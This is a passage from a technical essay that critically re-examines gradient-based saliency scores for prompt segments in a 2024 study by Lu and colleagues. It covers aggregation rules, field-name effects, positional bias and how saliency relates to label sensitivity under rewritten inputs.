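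Adding unimportant text to a segment can raise the sum of its scores while lowering their mean. If someone added 20 neutral words with a score of 0.5 each to the test input, and the other scores stayed the same, the sum would rise from 60 to 70 and the mean would fall from 3 to 1.75. The mean can therefore fall even when the model responds just as strongly to the original words.

Wang and colleagues use a rule that falls between the sum and the mean. They calculate a signed score for each token with integrated gradients, add up the absolute values and divide by the square root of the segment's length. For a segment with $N$ tokens $o_1, \dots, o_N$, this gives

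$$\text{Strength}(X) = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lvert IG(o_n) \rvert}{\sqrt{N}}$$

They divide by $\sqrt{N}$ to avoid favoring longer segments. They take absolute values because a token that counts against the correct answer may still be important, for instance if it belongs to a wrong attempt that the model later learns from.

The square root reduces the advantage of long segments without removing it. If two segments have the same mean absolute score and one is four times as long, the longer one has twice the strength. In one set of reasoning chains, the segments that Wang and colleagues classed as important made up about 33% of segments but 45% of tokens. They attribute this difference to unimportant segments often repeating earlier text or breaking off early, but the formula may also have contributed.

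In the invented prompt, where no score is negative, the three rules give these shares of the total:

| Segment | Share by sum | Share by mean | Share with square-root correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 15% | 38% | 27% |
| Examples | 45% | 8% | 21% |
| Test input | 22% | 23% | 26% |
| Options | 18% | 31% | 26% |

Summing the token scores puts the examples first, with nearly half of the total, while averaging them puts the examples last and the instructions first. The square-root correction also puts the instructions first, but by so little that a slightly different token count could change the order. The test input has roughly the same share under every rule, but its rank varies between second and third.

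All three rules divide the sum by $N^p$, where $N$ is the segment's length and $p$ is 0 for the sum, ½ for the square-root correction and 1 for the mean. Other values of $p$ are possible. In the invented prompt, the test input narrowly leads at $p = 0.4$ and the options at $p = 0.445$, so any of the four segments can come first, depending on $p$.

There is little evidence on which rule works best. Wang and colleagues also tried plain sums, and models trained on the resulting segments performed about as well as those trained with the length correction. They preferred the correction because it better reduces the bias toward long segments. Their test depends only on which segments of a chain are selected, so two rules can perform equally well and still give quite different percentages. Publishing each segment's token count and mean score partly avoids this problem, because readers can then calculate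 all three versions for unsigned scores.

### How signed scores cancel

Token scores from gradient times input and integrated gradients can be positive or negative, so they can cancel when added up. A segment's total can therefore be near zero even if the model's answer depended heavily on that segment. Gradient norms avoid this problem because they are never negative.

Suppose two segments of four tokens have these signed scores:

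| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores | +4, -3, +2, -2 | +1, +1, +1, 0 |
| Signed sum | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of absolute values | 11 | 3 |
| Strength | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Consistency | 0.09 | 1 |

B is three times as important as A by the signed sum, but A is nearly four times as important as B by the sum of absolute values. The signed sum measures the tokens' net push toward the label, whereas the absolute sum measures their total push in either direction. A film review that praises the plot and condemns the acting could resemble segment A. Its signed sum might be close to zero, which would wrongly suggest that the model had ignored the review.

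The last row is another measure from Wang and colleagues, which they call direction consistency:

$$\text{Consistency}(X) = \frac{\left\lvert \sum_{n} IG(o_n) \right\rvert}{\sum_{n} \lvert IG(o_n) \rvert}$$

A segment's consistency is 1 when all its nonzero token scores have the same sign and 0 when positive and negative scores cancel completely. Wang and colleagues treated segments with very high consistency as less useful for training, because they often restated or confirmed what the model had already worked out. When the small model always output its most likely token, excluding segments with consistency above 0.8 left accuracy unchanged at 46.9% and reduced the average output from 14,715 tokens to 13,506.

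For a prompt, consistency could be useful alongside a segment's score, since it shows whether the tokens in the test input mostly favour one label or favour different labels. It doesn't show which label they mostly favour, because the formula discards the sign of the total.

Taking absolute values breaks the completeness of integrated gradients, because the absolute scores generally add up to more than the change in output from the baseline. Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ changes the total again. A segment with 30% of the total strength therefore didn't necessarily cause 30% of the change in output.

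### Difference, ratio and share

Segment scores can be compared in several ways. If the prompt has a mean score of 5 and the test input has a mean score of 3, the difference is 2, the ratio of test input to prompt is 60%, and the test input's share of the sum of the two means is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%.

If every gradient doubles, the means become 10 and 6. The difference rises to 4, but the ratio and share stay the same. Gradients can grow like this for reasons unrelated to how the model uses the text. For example, a programmer could halve all the embeddings and have the model double them before its first layer. The outputs would stay the same, but every gradient with respect to the embeddings would be twice as large. Differences are therefore hard to compare between models. Changing the prompt can also affect the size of all the gradients at once.

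For example, when Lu and colleagues replaced the question in the grammaticality prompt with a statement of the correct answer, the prompt's lead over the test input in GPT-JT-6B's scores nearly doubled when measured as a difference (from 8.57 to 16.01, in thousandths) but hardly changed when measured as a ratio (from 32.7% to 32.3%). They used the difference when they compared saliency with sensitivity.

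A ratio removes this problem but can become very large when the segment in the denominator has a score near zero. Readers can also easily mistake a ratio for a share. With two segments, a ratio $r$ corresponds to a share of $r/(1+r)$, so if the ratio of test input to prompt is 32.7%, the test input's share is 24.6%.

Shares add up to 100% and work for any number of segments, but they can depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. Suppose the examples in the invented prompt consist of ten solved items, each with 12 tokens and a mean score of 1. If we treat each item as its own segment, the instructions' share by mean falls from 38% to 23%, because the total now includes nine more segments. Their share with the square-root correction falls from 27% to 19%. Their share by sum stays at 15%, because splitting a segment doesn't change the total. Signed sums can also produce shares above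 100% or below zero. For example, segments with scores of +6 and -2 have shares of 150% and -50%.

The number of segments affects one of the published comparisons. For commonsense questions, Lu and colleagues used a two-segment prompt and a four-segment prompt. In one example, the four-segment prompt starts with the background fact "Electronic maps are the modern version of paper atlas", then asks what GPS services have replaced and lists five options. The mean scores for the four-segment version were 2.56 for the knowledge, 4.33 for the input, 6.37 for the options and 12.86 for the prompt. The input's share was 27.2% in the two-segment version and 16.6% in the four-segment version, and they concluded that input tokens were relatively more relevant in the two-segment version.

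However, the 16.6% comes from dividing 4.33 by the sum of four means. If we count only the input and prompt segments, the share is 25.2%, which removes most of the gap. The prompt segment also contains different text in each version. It includes the options in the two-segment version, but in the four-segment version the knowledge, input and options each have their own segment, which leaves little in the prompt segment except field names such as "OUTPUT:".

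A fairer comparison would merge the options with the field names in the four-segment version. The merged mean would be between 6.37 and 12.86, depending on the number of tokens in each, so the input's share would be between 25% and 40%. The five options probably contain more tokens than the four field names, which would probably put the share in the upper part of this range. Adding the knowledge segment, which also lies outside the input, would lower the merged mean and raise the input's share further. If both versions were divided the same way, then, the input's share may well have been higher with the background fact than without it, which is the opposite of the published conclusion.

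### From one prompt to a dataset

Getting a result for a whole dataset requires averaging again. Lu and colleagues calculate each segment's mean for every instance and then average those means over the dataset, so each instance has equal weight. Pooling the tokens from all the instances would instead give long texts more weight. If one test sentence has 5 tokens with a mean of 6 and another has 20 tokens with a mean of 2, averaging per instance gives 4 and pooling gives 2.8. If longer sentences tend to have lower scores per token, pooling will make the test input look less important.

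The ratio of test-input to prompt scores also depends on whether we divide before or after averaging across instances. Suppose the test input and prompt have mean scores of 1 and 10 in one instance and 6 and 4 in another. The ratios are 10% and 150%, which average 80%. Averaging the scores first gives 3.5 and 7, a ratio of 50%. When we average the ratios, a single instance with a low prompt score can strongly affect the result.

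Lu and colleagues average within each dataset, divide, and then average the ratios over 15 combinations of dataset and prompt. For GPT-JT-6B this gives 26.5%, while dividing the overall averages gives 25.9%. The order of averaging and dividing makes little difference here because the 15 ratios are fairly similar, from 17% to 36%.

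## What the 2024 study found about instructions and test inputs

Lu and colleagues found that prompt tokens had higher saliency scores than test input tokens every time they compared the two, including in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and prompt for which they split the scores between prompt and input. On GPT-JT-6B, the model with the most complete results, mean scores averaged 12.56 thousandths for prompt tokens and 3.25 thousandths for input tokens. They take this to mean that prompt text, such as instructions, is more relevant to the output than the item the model has to label.

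The gap is too consistent to be chance, but calculations from the published tables suggest that much of it comes from field names such as "ANSWER:" rather than from instructions. Two of the study's narrower claims also fail the same kind of check.

### Datasets and prompts

The saliency experiments covered five datasets, all with numbered options.

| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Options | Test items |
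|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2 | 527 |
| SST2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 872 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2 | 277 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 3 | 1,000 |
| CSQA | Which answer to a commonsense question is right | 5 | 1,220 |

Lu and colleagues computed scores for four prompts. The first, base_b, contains a question that states the task and the options, like the earlier grammaticality prompt. The second, zero_b, replaces the question with the correct answer, so the model reads "SENTENCE: Julie and Jenny arrived first. The answer is 1. ANSWER:" and only has to repeat the digit. CFP (context-faithful prompting) presents the sentence as something Bob said, and its question is whether the sentence is acceptable "in Bob's opinion". GKP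 (generated knowledge prompting) is the CSQA prompt with the added background fact.

The four models form two pairs, GPT-J-6B with GPT-JT-6B and T5-770M with Flan-T5-770M. The second model in each pair is instruction-tuned, meaning it was trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. The tables give base_b, zero_b and CFP scores for both GPT models, GKP scores for GPT-JT only, and only zero_b scores for the two T5 models. The paper's diagrams leave out the solved examples, so the calculations below treat those examples as outside both segments.

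### Field names and the size of the gap

For GPT-JT, each cell below gives the mean score of the test input followed by that of the prompt tokens, in thousandths.

| Dataset | base_b (question) | zero_b (answer given) | CFP (Bob's opinion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 4.17 / 12.74 | 7.65 / 23.66 | 3.75 / 11.43 |
| CSQA | 2.68 / 7.41 | 2.25 / 8.02 | 2.37 / 7.06 |
| MNLI | 3.10 / 12.79 | 3.61 / 17.18 | 1.68 / 6.71 |
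| RTE | 1.95 / 9.48 | 3.22 / 18.95 | 1.53 / 7.32 |
| SST2 | 3.09 / 12.59 | 4.99 / 22.32 | 2.77 / 10.70 |

The prompt tokens score highest with zero_b on every dataset, even though zero_b has no instruction. Its only text outside the test input is the answer statement and the field names. Lu and colleagues also scored the answer statement separately. On CoLA its mean was 12.82, compared with 23.66 for all the prompt tokens, so the field names must have scored much higher than the answer statement.

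We can estimate how much higher from the paper's token diagrams. The CoLA version of zero_b has 12 prompt tokens, five in "The answer is 1." and seven in "SENTENCE:" and "ANSWER:". Their mean of 23.66 gives a total of about 284. The answer statement accounts for 64 of that, which leaves 220 for the seven field-name tokens, or about 31 each. That is four times the mean for the sentence and more than twice the mean for the answer that the model has to copy. The same calculation for SST2, which has the same layout, gives about 29. Of the five datasets, only CSQA has a higher mean for the answer statement (13.50) than for the whole prompt (8.02).

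The paper has no such breakdown for base_b, so it doesn't show how the words of the question compare with the words of the test sentence. If field names score as far above the surrounding text there as they do in zero_b, the question's words may score only modestly higher than the test sentence's. These averages support the claim that prompt tokens score higher than input tokens, but they don't establish that instructions do.

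The high means for zero_b are also partly due to prompt length. On CoLA, base_b has about 23 prompt tokens with a mean saliency of 12.74, which gives a total of about 293, compared with 284 for zero_b. The total barely changed, but the mean nearly doubled because zero_b has about half as many prompt tokens.

This doesn't explain why the mean for the test input also rose, from 4.17 to 7.65, for the same sentences. Perhaps the model's response to the sentence did get steeper. The rise could also come from the units. Lu and colleagues give the scores "in permillage". Their formula divides only by the number of tokens in the segment, but the software may have first scaled the scores so that the whole text, including the examples, added up to one. Every token would then get a larger score in a shorter text. With sentences of about ten tokens, the two segments would total 335 thousandths with base_b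 and 360 with zero_b, leaving roughly two thirds for the solved examples. This scaling is a guess. It wouldn't affect a ratio within one prompt, but it would affect comparisons of raw scores or differences across prompts.

GPT-JT was also bad at several of these tasks. With base_b and the most likely output at each step, it got 47.8% of CoLA sentences and 27.0% of MNLI pairs right, while uniform guessing would get 50% and 33%. On SST2 it got 78.4% right with base_b but only 54.1% with CFP, where guessing would get 50%. The ratio of test-input to prompt score was almost the same for both prompts, 24.5% with base_b and 25.9% with CFP, even though base_b worked much better.

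### The added background fact

Field names again had the highest saliency in the four-segment split for GKP. The template has no instruction, so the prompt segment appears to contain only field names, and its mean was about three times that of the question (12.86 against 4.33).

The question's published share fell from 27.2% with base_b to 16.6% with GKP because the first was calculated over two segments and the second over four. Averaging the three non-input means with equal weight gives a GKP share of about 37%. The base_b share also looks slightly too high, because the table's means, 2.68 and 7.41, give 26.6%.

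Lu and colleagues saw the lower share as consistent with GKP making the models less sensitive to changes in the question. For GPT-JT, the only model with both numbers, sensitivity on CSQA was only slightly lower with GKP (48.3%) than with base_b (49.1%).

They also infer from the knowledge segment's low score that the generated fact isn't very relevant to the prediction. An average over a whole sentence is a poor basis for that inference. In the question about GPS services, the fact contains the correct option, "atlas". If "atlas" scored 12 and nine other tokens scored 1.5 each, the segment's mean would be 2.55, almost exactly the published 2.56, even though "atlas" would score about as high as the field names.

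Accuracy doesn't settle the question either. Switching from base_b to GKP raised accuracy for GPT-JT (24.1% to 32.0%) and Flan-T5-770M (26.1% to 76.0%), but lowered it for the two strongest models, text-davinci-003 (80.0% to 74.6%) and Flan-T5-11B (80.6% to 77.0%). Besides adding the fact, GKP changes the layout and gives the options their own field name. Isolating the fact's contribution would require deleting it and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and the paper reports no such test.

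### Models with and without instruction tuning

Lu and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models "focus" more on prompt tokens than their untuned counterparts do. A lower ratio of test-input to prompt score means a relatively higher score for the prompt. This ratio averages 26.5% for GPT-JT and 28.5% for the untuned GPT-J, and 36.0% for Flan-T5 and 69.8% for the untuned T5.

Those averages cover different prompts, since the T5 models only have results for zero_b. Here are the ratios for all four models with zero_b alone.

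| Dataset | GPT-J | GPT-JT (tuned) | T5 | Flan-T5 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 28.5% | 32.3% | 65.8% | 33.5% |
| CSQA | 32.7% | 28.1% | 89.9% | 58.7% |
| MNLI | 22.0% | 21.0% | 70.9% | 34.3% |
| RTE | 18.4% | 17.0% | 50.2% | 25.5% |
| SST2 | 22.7% | 22.4% | 72.2% | 27.9% |
| Average | 24.8% | 24.1% | 69.8% | 36.0% |

The drop for T5 is at least 24 points on every dataset. Both models receive identical text and have the same architecture, so the difference must come from their training. Nearly all of the change is in the prompt's average score, which rises from 12.06 to 21.42, while the input's falls only from 8.30 to 7.07.

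The GPT result is much weaker. With zero_b, the two models' ratios differ by less than a point on average, and on CoLA the tuned model has the higher ratio. Over all three prompts, GPT-JT's ratio is lower in 13 of 15 combinations, which looks like a real tendency, but in five of the 13 the gap is a point or less. The prompt's score minus the input's grows a lot with tuning, from 5.97 to 9.31, but mostly because GPT-JT scores higher on both, with 1.5 times GPT-J's score for the prompt and 1.4 times for the input.

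The study also compared only two pairs of models, and the size of the effect differed between them. Another paper provides some evidence for the effect's direction. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) put instructions in front of ordinary sentences and measured how much the attention weights changed. They changed in LLaMA, which had no instruction tuning, and in Alpaca and Vicuna, which did. In the deeper layers, the change shrank in LLaMA but grew in the two tuned models. Meaningless text in front of the sentences didn't produce this pattern. This supports the idea that tuning makes models more responsive to instructions, but the experiment measured attention rather than gradients, so it doesn't show how large the saliency split should be.

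In the saliency results, though, the prompt tokens that Flan-T5 responds to strongly are not instructions. With zero_b, they are field names and a printed answer, and Flan-T5 often failed to repeat that answer.

### Flan-T5 and the printed answer

Most of the models in the study could copy a digit from the prompt, but with zero_b, Flan-T5-770M averaged 38.8% accuracy and the much larger Flan-T5-11B averaged 73.8%. Lu and colleagues explain this with saliency. The ratio of the test input's score to the score of the tokens in "The answer is 1." was 38.1% for Flan-T5-770M and 24.3% for GPT-JT. They say Flan-T5 "focuses" less on the answer.

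The figure for GPT-JT seems to contain a mistake. It is the ratio of the input's mean over all 15 combinations of dataset and prompt (3.25) to the answer statement's mean over only the five zero_b results (13.37). Over those same five results, the input's mean is 4.34, which makes the ratio 32.5% and shrinks the gap between the two models from 14 points to less than six.

The individual datasets fit the explanation even less well. The ratios below are again of test input to answer statement, and the accuracies are for zero_b.

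| Dataset | GPT-JT ratio | Flan-T5-770M ratio | Flan-T5-770M accuracy | Flan-T5-11B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 16.7% | 52.0% | 78.3% | 30.9% |
| CoLA | 59.7% | 42.7% | 43.1% | 96.2% |
| SST2 | 39.6% | 38.8% | 36.1% | 98.8% |
| MNLI | 27.2% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 77.9% |
| RTE | 22.0% | 27.8% | 12.6% | 65.0% |

On CoLA and SST2, Flan-T5-770M has a lower ratio than GPT-JT, so by this measure it focuses more on the answer, yet it still gets most items wrong. Its accuracy and ratio rank the five datasets in the same order, so it does best where the test input scores highest relative to the answer statement. If neglect of the answer caused the failures, it should do worst there. With only five datasets, the matching order may be a coincidence.

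The two Flan-T5 models also fail on different datasets. CSQA is the smaller model's best dataset and the larger model's worst, so scores from the smaller model can hardly explain both models' failures.

Elsewhere in the paper, Lu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They read Flan-T5-11B's outputs and found that it tended to answer in words instead of digits unless the prompt listed the numbered options. The smaller model's accuracy fits this. It got 12.6% on RTE, where choosing between two digits at random would get about 50%, so it must have either written something other than a digit very often or consistently picked the wrong digit. With another prompt that lacks instructions, it produced a digit for 1,218 of 1,220 CSQA questions but only 208 of 277 RTE pairs and 497 of 872 SST2 sentences. CSQA is also the task on which it did best with zero_b.

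Answers in the wrong format also complicate the saliency scores. The paper defines the score for "the output token". If that means whatever token the model produced, some of Flan-T5's scores explain why it produced a word, and GPT-JT's explain why it produced a digit.

### Memory, copied digits and position

Lu and colleagues call the low scores for test inputs counter-intuitive, because the input contains information the model needs. They suggest that memory may play "an overwhelming role". On this reading, the models saw similar items in training and don't have to rely much on the test input, while the prompt tokens trigger the memories and indicate the task. They add that too much emphasis on the prompt might contribute to hallucination, and cite other researchers' finding that instruction tuning makes models more inclined to agree with users.

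The suggestion that the model infers the task is plausible, but the suggestion that it remembers items is harder to reconcile with the results. A model that had memorised a sentence's label would still have to read the sentence to know which label to recall, so such memory should depend on the input tokens. A model that can do without the input because it remembers the material should also answer correctly, but GPT-JT often didn't on CoLA or MNLI. Comparing familiar items with ones written after the model's training would test this more directly, but the study doesn't make that comparison.

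Copying is another possible explanation. The score is computed for the logit of a digit, and that digit usually appears in the prompt, as in "(0) unacceptable" or "The answer is 1." To answer sensibly, a model must infer from the prompt that it should output a digit, so the tokens that supply the digits may get high scores even when the test sentence determines which digit it outputs. Yin and Neubig's contrastive score would help separate the effect of needing a digit from the effect of choosing one digit over another. Copying could explain why the options score higher than the question in GKP, but not why the field names, which contain no digits, score higher still.

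Token position may explain more. In the CoLA version of base_b, only "SENTENCE:" comes before the test sentence, while the question and then "ANSWER:" come after it. Most prompt tokens are therefore closer to the answer than the input tokens are, and several studies have found that tokens closer to the answer have larger gradients.

*Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) used nearly the same score as Lu and colleagues, the L2 norm of the gradient of the predicted answer's logit, on 20 test questions per task. The text nearest the answer had the strongest effect, with a smaller rise at the very beginning. This pattern held for ordinary language models, which write from left to right, and to a lesser degree for diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. If location made no difference, the scores would be roughly equal along the whole text.

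Some of this effect is built into the network. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) predicts how much influence each position should have from the structure of the model, and compares the prediction with gradient norms in models of 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. For one model that uses ALiBi, a scheme that weakens attention with distance, the prediction matched the gradients without using the content of the text. To check the gradient measure, the paper repeated the comparison by blanking out tokens instead. The influence of nearby text is therefore probably real and not an artifact of using gradients, but nearly any text in that position would have it, whether or not it was an instruction.

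*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), which used a related gradient method, found that the bias toward recent tokens grows steadily from the first layer to the last and is stronger for function words, such as "is" and "or", than for content words. A question like "Is this (0) unacceptable, or (1) acceptable?" has a high proportion of function words and is close to the answer.

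The GKP scores fit this account well. The knowledge comes first in the text, then the question, then the options, and their mean scores rise in that order, from 2.56 to 4.33 to 6.37. RTE also fits, with the lowest average ratio of test-input to prompt score in all four models. Its test inputs are pairs of sentences, and the first sentence can be very long, which puts many input tokens far from the answer. But a long input might also contain more words that don't matter, so this is weaker evidence than the GKP order.

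Position is not the only factor, however. *Backward Lens* (2024) examined gradients inside GPT2-xl while editing facts the model had learned. These gradients are used to update the model's weights and are not saliency scores, but the paper averaged their size over parts of the prompt. The last token had large gradients in one range of layers, as the position account would suggest. The name of the fact's subject had large gradients in the earliest layers, regardless of where the prompt ended, and most other tokens had gradients close to zero. Position also can't explain why Flan-T5 and T5 differ so much on the same text.

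One could separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of its position by putting the instruction first. One of the study's prompts does this, starting with "INSTRUCTION: determine whether each sentence was (1) acceptable or (0) unacceptable", then giving the sentence, and ending with "OUTPUT:". If the instruction still scored well above the sentence, position couldn't be the reason. But Lu and colleagues ran that prompt only on text-davinci-003, for which they have no gradients.

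## Whether the split predicts reactions to changed inputs

If a model's answer hardly depends on the test input, rewriting the input should rarely change the answer. We can therefore test the saliency split by rewriting inputs and counting how often the answer changes. Lu and colleagues did this for GPT-JT and found that the further the prompt's mean saliency score exceeded the test input's, the less often the predicted label changed (a correlation of -0.76). They conclude that the scores explain why some prompts make models more stable.

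The correlation depends heavily on zero_b, the prompt that includes the correct answer. Without zero_b, it weakens to -0.57 and is no longer statistically significant. Calculations from the published tables also show that the test input's score is related to label changes in the opposite direction to what the theory predicts.

### Measuring sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, Lu and colleagues run the model on the original item and on $n$ rewritten versions of it, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They then calculate

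$$s = 1 - \frac{f_m}{n+1}$$

where $f_m$ is how often the most common prediction occurs. Suppose a model labels a sentence 0 and labels four rewritten versions 0, 0, 1 and 0. The most common label occurs four times out of five, so the sensitivity is 0.2, or 20%. If all five labels agree, it is zero.

Across models and prompts, average sensitivity had a correlation of -0.88 with average accuracy. Lu and colleagues therefore propose sensitivity, which can be measured without knowing the right answers, as a stand-in for accuracy when no labelled data are available.

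The rewriting method comes from *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021). It uses the language model XLNet to replace a stretch of the text with words that fit the context. For "funny" in "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", XLNet's suggestions included "honest", "beautiful" and "bleak". "Bleak" turns a positive review into a negative one, so a good classifier should change its label. Low sensitivity therefore isn't always a merit, and a model that answered 0 to every input would have a sensitivity of zero.

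Some rewrites make no sense. When Hahn and colleagues showed people rewritten film reviews, they answered "makes no sense" 11% to 18% of the time, depending on how the researchers had trained XLNet. Lu and colleagues checked 223 rewrites of CSQA questions and judged 44 of them noisy. In one, "Where are you likely to find a hamburger?" had become "prime over byEL are you 'happy' hamburger?" Lu and colleagues don't consider this a problem because they treat CSQA as a control.

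Sensitivity also depends on the number of answer options. With five predictions and two options, one label must occur at least three times, so sensitivity can't exceed 40%. With five options it can reach 80%. Five random guesses per item would give an average sensitivity of about 31% with two options, 44% with three and 54% with five. GPT-JT's sensitivity with base_b was 28% to 31% on the three datasets with two options, 44% on MNLI (three options) and 49% on CSQA (five options).

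These numbers are suspiciously close to what guessing would produce. The comparison assumes four rewrites per item, a little below the CSQA sample's average of 4.5, and GPT-JT wasn't guessing on SST2, where it got 78% right. But its accuracy on CoLA and MNLI was no better than chance. The program also sampled the model's outputs at a temperature of 0.8, so it could produce different labels for identical text when two labels were about equally likely.

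### From gradients to label changes

Lu and colleagues connect saliency to sensitivity in one sentence: the rewrites affect only input tokens, which are less relevant to the output. We can spell this out with the definition of a gradient. If a rewrite changes the embedding of each input token $x_i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, the logit changes by about

$$\Delta M \approx \sum_{i \in \text{input}} g(x_i) \cdot \delta_i, \qquad \lvert \Delta M \rvert \lesssim \sum_{i \in \text{input}} S(x_i)\, \max_j \lvert \delta_{i,j} \rvert$$

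Changing a token can move the logit by at most the token's L1 saliency score times the largest change to any one number in its embedding. So if the input tokens have low scores, changing them shouldn't move the logit much, and the label should usually stay the same.

By this argument, the input's score should correlate positively with sensitivity. The argument implies nothing about the prompt's score, because the prompt's embeddings don't change and its gradients don't appear in the formula. The prompt's score could still help correct for differences in the overall size of gradients, but that requires dividing by it. Lu and colleagues instead subtract the input's score from it.

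The formula also uses the sum of the input scores, but the published scores are means. It holds only for small changes to embeddings, and replacing "funny" with "bleak" is a large change.

### Recalculating the correlation

Each cell below gives GPT-JT's prompt score minus its input score, in thousandths, followed by its sensitivity.

| Dataset | base_b (question) | zero_b (answer given) | CFP (Bob's opinion) |
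|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8.57 / 30.2% | 16.01 / 0.0% | 7.68 / 28.4% |
| CSQA | 4.73 / 48.8% | 5.77 / 0.0% | 4.69 / 49.9% |
| MNLI | 9.69 / 43.8% | 13.57 / 3.1% | 5.03 / 42.7% |
| RTE | 7.53 / 30.6% | 15.73 / 0.4% | 5.79 / 29.8% |
| SST2 | 9.50 / 28.2% | 17.33 / 0.3% | 7.93 / 28.8% |

The correlation of -0.76 is across these 15 cells. Lu and colleagues report in a footnote that the correlation without zero_b is -0.57 (p = 0.083). The other correlations in the next table are recalculated from the published averages and don't appear in the paper.

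| Saliency measure | Predicted sign | All 15 cells | Without zero_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt minus input | Negative | -0.76 | -0.57 |
| Prompt alone | None | -0.74 | -0.52 |
| Input alone | Positive | -0.53 | -0.25 |
| Input divided by prompt | Positive | +0.39 | +0.43 |

The prompt's score alone does almost as well as the published difference, even though it has no role in the first-order argument. The input's score should matter most, but its correlation has the wrong sign. The ratio's correlation has the predicted sign, but at +0.39 it isn't significant with 15 cells (p is about 0.15). These p-values are probably too low, since the cells come from five datasets, each used with three prompts, and so aren't independent.

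Most of the published correlation comes from the difference between zero_b and the other two prompts. The model can answer a zero_b prompt by copying the printed digit, which stays the same when the sentence is rewritten, so sensitivity is close to zero regardless of the gradients. A variable that records only whether a prompt prints the answer has a correlation of -0.92 with sensitivity.

The correlation that remains without zero_b comes largely from CSQA, which has the highest sensitivity and some of the smallest differences between prompt and input scores. CSQA also has the most answer options and the noisiest rewrites, and either could raise its sensitivity. If we remove CSQA as well, the correlation across the remaining eight cells is -0.13.

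Comparing prompts on the same dataset avoids the problem of different option counts. From base_b to CFP, the difference between prompt and input scores falls on all five datasets, so sensitivity should rise on all five. It rises on only two, CSQA and SST2. On MNLI, the difference falls by nearly half, from 9.69 to 5.03, while sensitivity falls slightly. The input's score also falls on every dataset, which predicts lower sensitivity, and sensitivity does fall on three of the five. Every change in sensitivity is under two percentage points, so all of them could be noise.

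Switching from base_b to zero_b has a much bigger effect. The input's score rises on four of the five datasets, yet sensitivity drops almost to zero. On RTE, for example, the input's score rises from 1.95 to 3.22 while sensitivity falls from 31% to 0.4%. Some of the rise in scores may be due to how the software scales them for shorter prompts, which wouldn't affect the ratio. The ratio falls on all five datasets, as the argument predicts, but on CoLA it falls only from 32.7% to 32.3%, which can hardly explain why sensitivity there drops from 30% to zero.

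Lu and colleagues also say the saliency scores explain why base_b, zero_b and CFP lead to lower sensitivity, but the published averages leave out the scores for the baseline, base_a, which gives the model little more than the bare test sentence. Across all the models, adding the question in base_b reduced average sensitivity from 51% to 24% on RTE and from 33% to 22% on CoLA. Without saliency scores for base_a, we can't tell whether the input's score fell too. With base_a, the models were right on only 23% of RTE pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two digits. Many of their outputs may not have been digits, in which case the question may have made the labels more stable by making the format clear.

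### How far an input is from a different label

A logit can change a lot without changing the label. If the logit for "0" is 9 and the logit for "1" is 3, the first can fall by 5 and the model will still predict "0". The label changes only when the gap between the two closes, and the gradient of one logit doesn't measure how that gap changes.

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, derived a formula for this. They wanted to train image classifiers whose decisions would survive small changes to the image, so they needed to estimate the margin, which is the smallest change that produces a tie between two classes. In the notation used here for a prompt with two labels, their first-order estimate is

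$$d \approx \frac{\lvert M(0 \mid x) - M(1 \mid x) \rvert}{\lVert \nabla_x M(0 \mid x) - \nabla_x M(1 \mid x) \rVert_q}$$

The numerator is the gap between the logits, and the denominator is the size of Yin and Neubig's contrastive gradient. If we measure a change by the largest change in any one embedding coordinate, $q$ is 1 and the denominator is the contrastive L1 norm summed over the tokens that can change.

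In an invented example, one prompt gives a gap of 0.2 and a contrastive score of 20 for the input, so a change of 0.01 produces a tie. Another prompt gives a gap of 6 and a score of 40, so a tie requires a change of 0.15. The input's saliency is twice as high with the second prompt, but the input has to move 15 times as far before the label changes.

This could explain the zero_b results. Printing "The answer is 1." probably gives "1" a large lead, so the label stays the same even if the sentence has a higher score than before. Lu and colleagues don't report the gaps, but their sampling procedure gives indirect evidence of their size. With two labels and a temperature of 0.8, the program would output the less likely label 44% of the time if the gap were 0.2, but only about once in 1,800 times if it were 6. On CoLA, zero_b had a sensitivity of 0.00% over 527 sentences and their rewrites, which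 would be very unlikely unless the gaps were large.

Lu and colleagues come close to this explanation elsewhere in the paper. Sensitivity was lower when the model always output the most likely token than when it sampled. They infer from this that the label probabilities must be close together for items with high sensitivity, but they don't use this observation in their discussion of saliency.

Studies of reworded prompts also found that answers change more often when the model is less confident. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models with 12 versions of each prompt. Models that gave the correct answer a higher probability were more consistent across the versions, and the paper describes prompt sensitivity as essentially a reflection of confidence.

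*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found something similar in a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. It used entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over several answers, to predict which answers would change when the question was reworded. An answer that changed had higher entropy than one that didn't about 82% of the time. Before extra training to stabilise it, the model changed 74% of its answers when questions were reworded, even though it was right 78.7% of the time.

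Both studies reworded the text around the item, whereas Lu and colleagues altered the item itself. Neither result shows that margins explain the 2024 numbers. One could test this by comparing items within a single prompt, since an average over the whole dataset can't show which items change label. If margins do explain the numbers, then among the 527 CoLA sentences with base_b, those with a small gap relative to their contrastive score should change label most often.

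### A bound for reworded prompts

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, applied the first-order argument to changes in the prompt. They reworded only the template around each question, for example from "Please answer the following question" to "Could you provide a response to the following question". They studied how much the log probability of the correct answer changed.

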